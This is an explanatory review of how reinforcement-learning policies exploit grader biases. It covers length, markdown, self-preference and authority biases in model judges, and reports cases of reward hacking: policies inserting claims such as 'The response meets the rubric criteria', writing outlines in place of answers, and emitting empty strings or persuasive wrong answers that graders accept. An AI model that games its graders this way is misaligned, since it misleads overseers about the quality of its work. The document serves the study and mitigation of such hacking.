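# How reinforcement learning policies discover and exploit systematic grader biases

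## Model graders and their known biases

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. When another model assigns the score, that model is called the grader. Graders have biases, which means they give extra credit for features, such as length or tidy formatting, that do not make an answer better. Answers with these features earn higher rewards, so training can teach the policy to produce the features more often. If reward rises while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls, researchers call this reward hacking.

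Developers use models to grade model responses because most requests have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot check a condolence letter or advice about a rash, and the people who could are slow and expensive. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that truthfulness and safety have no simple algorithmic definition. Developers therefore train against a stand-in that always omits part of what they want.

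### The kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model that engineers have modified to output a single score instead of text. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, until it tends to score that answer higher. It learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which can include an authoritative tone that the annotators happened to like.

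A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess answers. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual modes. In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer by itself, and in pairwise judging, it reads two answers and picks the better one. The same judge can rank the same two answers in opposite orders in the two modes.

A rubric judge checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the share it marks as met can serve as the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this method with extending reinforcement learning to open-ended answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the method can fail. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something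 that matters, such as concision.

A verifier compares the final answer with a reference or runs it against tests. It can be a plain program, but when a right answer can be worded in many ways, a model makes the comparison, and the verifier then has a model's weaknesses too. Even a flawless verifier checks only the result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

### One turn of the training loop

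Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The policy writes eight answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random, and the grader scores each one. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers above the average become a little more likely and answers below it a little less likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started. These steps repeat for each new prompt until the run ends.

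The policy gets a score without an explanation. If all eight answers explain the sky equally well and the grader adds half a point to the two longest, the scores only train the policy to write more. A bonus shared by all eight answers has no such effect, because it raises the average by the same amount.

### Bias and random error

A grader has a bias when edits that don't change an answer's quality still move its score in a consistent direction. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) requires a reliable judge of images and text to give *ŷ* ≈ *y*, where *y* is the score before such an edit and *ŷ* is the score after it.

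Scores also move for no reason at all. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had judges repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and one of them still flipped about 2.9% of its verdicts. A careful test has to subtract this. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice and each edited prompt once, and define

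excess = (share of verdicts that the edit changes) − (share that mere repetition changes).

If a fake citation changed 12% of verdicts and repetition changed 3%, the excess would be nine percentage points. In this test, an excess counts as a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above five points.

The distinction matters for training. Over thousands of scores random error mostly cancels, whereas a bias pushes the same way every time.

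### Length

CALM, the benchmark of judge biases that Lukassen and colleagues build on, illustrates verbosity bias with the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. A judge with this bias picks a longer, wrong answer that opens with "As we all know, in mathematics" over a short, correct one.

Length bias is hard to measure because longer answers often do contain more information. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) therefore used 50 pairs, each made up of an original answer and a version that a model had stretched to about 2.8 times the length without adding facts. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter, so it runs from −1 to +1. Soumik scored formatting bias the same way, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown.

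| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges from two families, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, favoured the padded answer. GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards brevity, but its result of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a margin of six pairs and could well be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the spread between judges. All five judges also took content into account, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter answer was a truncated version of it.

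A judge can also be biased against padding, and may then choose the worse answer when the better one is padded. CALM cannot detect this because it pads only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also pad the better answer in their tests of seven judges: two that CALM had used and five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Longer answers also tend to do better when the differences in length arise naturally. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight, though some of the extra length was presumably useful. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of length in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge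 Evaluation of Summaries*. When they didn't control the length of news summaries, the longer one won 74% of decided pairs, even though winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When they forced all summaries to a fixed length budget, the longer one won 57%.

### Formatting

In Soumik's table, the preference for markdown is larger than the length effect for every judge except Llama. This preference could be legitimate, since headings and bullets help some readers, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o was close at 53%, while the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators is a small sample, but the gap between them and those four judges is wide.

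*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tested for format bias using the same answer with and without a markdown bullet in front of it, and found that the result depends on the answer's length. A single number for a judge's "format bias" therefore describes only the kind of formatting and text tested.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality justifies. The main difficulty in measuring it is separating bias from real differences in quality. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the whole panel also ranked Opus first, so most of those wins were justified.

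Ansari and colleagues get around this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and all eight then ranked every set of answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer,

rank bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from its own model).

On average, the eight judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight showed this effect, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names made the effect slightly smaller, so the names were not what led judges to favor their own answers.

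Older results had suggested that much of the self-preference measured in model judges is an artefact. One method, from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), subtracts a gold judgment of quality from the score a judge gives its own answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that correcting for quality is not enough. A model that got a question wrong is often also unsure when it judges that question, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model and measured how often the judge voted for it. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and a smaller real effect remained.

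Uncertainty probably doesn't explain all of the medical result. An unsure judge ranks more or less at random, which moves every answer towards the middle of the list. That would raise weak answers, such as Qwen's, and lower strong ones, but Opus had the strongest answers and still moved them up by almost a place.

Self-preference persists even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used rubrics that a program can check, so they knew the correct verdict for each criterion. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall, so this ratio is based on few errors. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to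 10 points. On a third benchmark, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Much of self-preference seems to come from familiar writing. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open-weight model families and found that judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Those answers were also easier for the same-family judge to predict word by word, and controlling for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the models' own writing by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rate one another's picks. The judges showed no self-preference once the analysis controlled for quality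 and dropped two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

When a grader comes from the same model family as the policy, all the answers in a group share the family bonus, so the bonus alone does not distort training. It starts to matter if some answers read more like the grader's own writing than others.

### Authority, self-praise and order

A claim about an answer's source can change a judge's verdict even when the answer's content stays the same. CALM's example of authority bias attaches an invented textbook citation to the wrong answer to a comparison of 3.8 and 3.11. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers by author, and judges favoured experts over humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources. Chae and colleagues found that the words "your own selection" raised scores and "another language model" lowered them, regardless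 of who had made the selection. Tone can also affect verdicts. When *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive, the probability that judges favoured it rose by 4 to 11 points under the ordinary judging prompt.

An answer can also contain self-praise, such as a closing claim that it has covered every requirement in full. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists self-praise, along with flattery and verbosity, among the exploits of policies trained against rubric judges. CALM covers twelve biases but does not test for self-praise.

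Answer order is the oldest documented source of bias in model graders, and measurements of its effect conflict. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and found that they favoured either position by at most 0.04. Zarei and colleagues made judges choose between closely matched summaries, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs. The protocol explains part of the difference, since Soumik's judges could declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues also allowed ties and had the judge reflect on each criterion, order disagreements fell by 44% to 65%. The effect also varies by judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and order hardly affected Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 judges.

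Cheaper graders may reintroduce older biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

### What a fixed test leaves open

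A policy can't exploit order bias because it doesn't choose the position of its answer, but it can write more, add headings, invent a citation or praise itself. Even for biases the policy can exploit, the size of a bias in an audit poorly predicts how much the policy will learn to exploit it. If all of a policy's answers already use markdown, it has nothing to learn from a grader's preference for markdown, while a weaker bias may matter a great deal if the policy sometimes triggers it by accident.

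The audits are also all limited to a fixed set of answers and to edits that a researcher thought of beforehand. During training, a policy can produce outputs outside that set. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the grader's training data, where its scores are least reliable. A static test can show what a grader will accept, but it cannot show which of those weaknesses a policy will find, or what others it might find that nobody had thought to test.

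## Length, formatting and self-praise in trained policies

The first careful measurements of what policies do with a flawed grader used reward models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

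gain in gold score = *d* (α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one (a measure of how far training has moved it), and α and β are fitted constants. As *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) recounts, these constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes don't settle the matter, and Gao and colleagues noted internal findings that pointed the other way.

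*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of what policies learned was to write longer responses. Policies trained on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training on human preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended this finding to lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a marked format bias, which policies then readily exploited.

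Later experiments replace the gold reward model with a strong judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small judges and scored them with a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every policy eventually earned very high rewards from its training judge. The larger judge's score dropped to a very low level when the training judge gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the training judge reasoned, the score peaked higher but then also declined. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes cases where policies trained against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the gold judge used as the reference.

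### Rubric training with a weak and a strong grader

The most detailed account of rubric training is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each domain, changing only the grader, which they call the training verifier. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, the kind of cheap model developers often use for grading, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

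To tell exploitation from improvement, they had a panel of three frontier judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel never supplied any reward. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit on 300 test prompts and computed

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits).

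If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel of three judges rejects 65 of them, the rate is 65%. This estimate is conservative because a criterion counts toward the rate only if all three judges reject it.

| Run | Grader's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1× |
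| Science, weak grader | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4× |
| Medical, strong grader | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8× |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6× |

A ratio like this can rise just because real gains shrink while the grader keeps making its usual mistakes, so the panel's own score matters too. In the weak medical run, the policy did improve at first. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the grader's score kept rising. HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed the same pattern. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

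Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, ended with higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The panel also consists of models, and its advantage over the weak grader looks smaller when both are compared with human experts. On about 3,200 expert verdicts per domain, the panel's unanimous verdict scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weighs passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B also scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models that had not been optimized against either grader, so the panel could be more or less reliable on a trained policy's answers.

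Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader gave each of 53,447 false credits. In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, for example by explaining fewer items than required. In another 35% the grader credited something the answer had only implied, or a claim that lacked a required element, such as a recommendation without its reason. In the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. These errors probably reward length indirectly, because an answer that touches on more topics gives a lenient grader more to credit.

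A panel of frontier judges is expensive to consult throughout training, so they also tested a warning sign that doesn't need one. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view and then compared how probable those answers were under the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative and rises towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

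### Well-applied rubrics that favour worse answers

With the strong grader, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, and by the measure above, most of the gain was real. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the original model's answers with those from the end of the medical run with the strong grader, both with and without the rubric. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 of 500 prompts. Of these, the judges preferred the trained policy on 373 when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 when they didn't.

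Ratings from 1 to 7, given without the rubric, show where the trained policy lost ground:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that punish errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that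 punish errors or unwanted content.

Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones also tended to meet more of the "contains something" criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many of the other kind they met. Answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to make more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. So the longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. This explains some of the fall in factual correctness, since the rating scale counted errors without adjusting for the number of claims.

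The instructions for judging without the rubric also bias the comparison somewhat, because they told judges to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it is close to the conclusion being tested. No human readers made the same comparison. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers grew 1.7-fold, its overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of decided prompts.

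A stronger grader still reduced the decline. When GPT-5.4 rated answers without the rubric, the medical policy's overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. No run tested a rebalanced rubric with the same grader, so it is unclear whether the rubric's weighting causes the decline. *Checking the Checkers* does report that how developers write rubrics affects the result. Policies trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for policies whose rubrics were written with one.

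### Self-praise and padding in other systems

Some policies learn to praise their own answers. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes early training runs in which a Llama 4 Maverick policy inserted lines such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers. In the main version of that system, an answer received a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so a single sentence that misled the judge could raise the reward from 0 to 1. The developers fine-tuned the judge on expert verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric, one against "very verbose self-evaluation". They report that this solved the problem, and that the artifacts and overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria. They judged this by reading examples and give no rates.

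In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. Before reinforcement learning, one policy learned to imitate finished answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged rubric mentions or claims of correctness in 75.2% of this policy's answers. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, the policy wrote that the distribution "is derived", described its answer as at least 7000 words long and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to a second policy's answer that wrote out actual formulas.

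To estimate how much of the reward was undeserved, Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time ignoring such claims and quoting the text that met each criterion. The first policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The second policy had first been trained to match a larger model's word probabilities on its own drafts. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge evidently could recognize empty claims, but the ordinary grading prompt didn't instruct it to check for them. Regrading may still underestimate the undeserved reward, because answers with exploits that the keyword search missed kept their original scores.

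In another run, the larger model had written its sample answers without the instruction to maximize the score. The policy then learned to write outlines instead of answers. One response about solid-state drives included the instruction "Provide a quantitative example" and gave no proper explanation, but earned 30 out of 30 points. A rule for detecting lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the answers late in training. Some of those could have been legitimate advice, so the share alone is weak evidence, but regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

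Policies trained on creative writing can learn both padding and self-praise. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that, when trained against ordinary reward models, append long explanations of how perfectly the text meets the request, even when it doesn't. A judge that compared two texts and wrote a critique before scoring them was more resistant to exploitation in that training. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), the reward included a length target and penalties for repetition, and the policy sometimes met the target by repeating passages with slight changes that the penalties missed. The reward model also slightly favored sophisticated-sounding words.

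*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults found in stories during training. Three of the entries concern excessive length and describe stories of more than 2,000 words with repeated confrontations or several epilogues. One adds that lower-scored stories written for the same prompt were more focused, which is useful to know because GRPO learns from such differences within a group. However, a longer story can be better, and none of these three works on creative writing measures how often a bias caused the padding.

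There is less evidence on flattering tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites other reports on tone, but its own figures cover only a bias that the researchers deliberately added to the reward.

### Does a policy learn its judge's style?

Judges often favour their own writing, so a policy might learn to imitate the judge that grades it. No published experiment appears to show this. The existing evidence is about what judges prefer, and a preference becomes an exploit only if training moves the policy towards it.

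*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour text they find easy to predict, even when another model wrote it. A policy from any model family could therefore plausibly gain by writing more predictably. Predictability may not fully explain why judges prefer their own text, though. Pombal and colleagues compared only the answers that each judge found most predictable and still measured a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on a coding benchmark, where 1 would mean no preference. On HealthBench the ratio was just 1.03.

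*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a policy's exploit works only on judges from one model family, and its results suggest that the exploit works more broadly. Gemma-3-12B was trained to solve school mathematics problems with itself as the judge. In three of five runs, the share of answers it passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that matched the answer key stayed near 24%. Qwen3-4B, which belongs to another model family, also graded the answers in two of those three runs, and its rate of accepting wrong ones rose from 35% to 62% in one run and 64% in the other.

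The medical results of Mahmoud and colleagues offer a weaker hint. Their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, comes from OpenAI, as does GPT-5.4 on the panel. If training had taught the policy a style that OpenAI's models favor, GPT-5.4 should have favored the trained policy more than the other judges did. Instead, without the rubric, GPT-5.4 preferred the original model most often, on 73.0% of prompts, compared with 72.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 68.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But two models from one company needn't share a style, and the experiment wasn't designed to answer this question. A direct test would train copies of one policy against equally accurate judges from different families, then check whether each judge overrates the copy trained on its own verdicts more than the other judges do.

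## Empty strings and convincing wrong answers that graders accept

Padded or boastful responses usually still contain an answer, but some policies earn full reward with responses that contain a wrong answer or none at all. The key measure is the grader's false-positive rate, which is how often it accepts a given wrong or empty response as correct.

### Responses with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader. The grader was given the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and judged only whether the response matched the answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were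 just "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings with nothing after them. The grader marked about 90% of these responses as correct. The run used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, and its small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

They then gave ten such responses, including a lone colon and a blank space, to twelve graders on five sets of questions. The table shows results for seven of them. The last column gives each grader's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses with human-checked verdicts.

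| Grader | False-positive rate, average | False-positive rate, worst case | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely predicts this weakness. Llama 3-70B and Master-RM-7B score two points apart on VerifyBench, but Llama 3-70B accepts four in five empty responses and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. The instructions didn't cause the weakness either, since the prompt for the general-purpose models told them to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

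A bigger grader isn't reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model hardly agreed with human verdicts. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves, find that their own solution matches the correct answer, and accept the response without really checking it. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt so that the grader had nothing to solve. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On NaturalReasoning, which has more open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

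Having the grader reason step by step and take a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Blocking known strings wouldn't be enough, because close variants also work. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the GSM8K problems.

Retraining worked much better. To build Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the ten test strings was in this data, so the grader had learned more than a list of strings to reject. But the test used fixed strings, and a policy in training could find others.

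Newer graders may also be harder to fool. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 patterns of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, which accepted essentially one of them.

### Rule-based and model-based verifiers

When a correct answer exists, a developer could avoid these tricks by comparing answers with a plain program, but such programs reject too many correct answers to be much of a solution on their own. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers in mathematics. The answers these verifiers accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, for example because the policy wrote 45° where the answer key had π/4. They missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote the responses, and on a general science dataset one widely used verifier recognized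 just 47% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important in training when answers are harder to check.

Huang and colleagues tried a combination in which a model looks only at the answers that the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used either of two small models for this second look. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, straight off the shelf. The other was a copy of it that they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate and the training worse:

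| | Off-the-shelf model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 68% | 73% |
| Share of correct answers accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Policy's best average on six mathematics benchmarks | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Exploitation during training | none seen | from about step 450 |

With rules alone, the policy's best average was 55.0, so exploitation erased most of the gain from the second look. GPT-4o, a stronger grader, scored the policy's answers as a reference but supplied no reward. Around step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's score did not, and towards the end GPT-4o's score fell steeply. The policy had mostly switched to writing a single character, such as "{", or long gibberish. On the science dataset, the two scores diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best result on a graduate-level science test was 35.9%,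 slightly below its 36.4% before training.

Fixed tests give mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning made the verifier easier to fool. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the off-the-shelf model, but it accepted gibberish about half as often (10.6% against 20.8%). Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf model. Category averages also hide large differences between strings. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the off-the-shelf model on 13%.

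xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted trick answers in both the fixed tests and training. In the tests, it accepted at most 1.1% of the main kinds of trick answer. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. They think that written reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunity to influence the verdict. That may be right, but xVerify also differs from the exploited verifier in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

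### Persuasive errors when the judge has no answer key

A judge that doesn't know the correct answer can either solve the problem itself or decide whether the response seems right. Chenyu Zhou argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that judges mostly go by whether the response seems right, and that training then favours errors that look right.

The experiments use self-play, in which one model is both policy and judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and then graded them without an answer key. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, making the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against an answer key. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to this key, and the reward didn't use it, so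 training couldn't have optimized against it.

The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%. The gap between the two figures depends on both kinds of grading error:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate) − accuracy × (share of correct answers rejected).

The gap therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and training brought the gap to 74. A gap that large requires a policy that is usually wrong, and Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and asking for only an answer and a short trace. When the model could reason normally, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. The 74-point gap is therefore a guide to problems near the limit of a policy's ability, not to everyday arithmetic.

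The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic, so the policy wasn't relying on padding or strange symbols. In a control run that used the answer key as the reward and kept everything else the same, the gap stayed flat and accuracy rose by three points. This suggests that the cause was the judge's verdicts rather than DPO.

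Asking the judge to be more careful did little. Even when prompted to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate dropped to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing the policy's answer biases the judge's own solution towards it. But the stricter procedure also replaced an overall score with a simple match, which may account for part of the improvement.

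This is compatible with the suspicion that large graders accept empty strings because they solve the problem themselves. A grader that solves the problem can compare its solution with the answer key and leave out the response, whereas Zhou's procedure forces it to compare its solution with the response.

The procedure also works as a reward. When Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The procedure requires a final answer that can be matched against the judge's and a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, writing its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

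### Judges that reason before scoring

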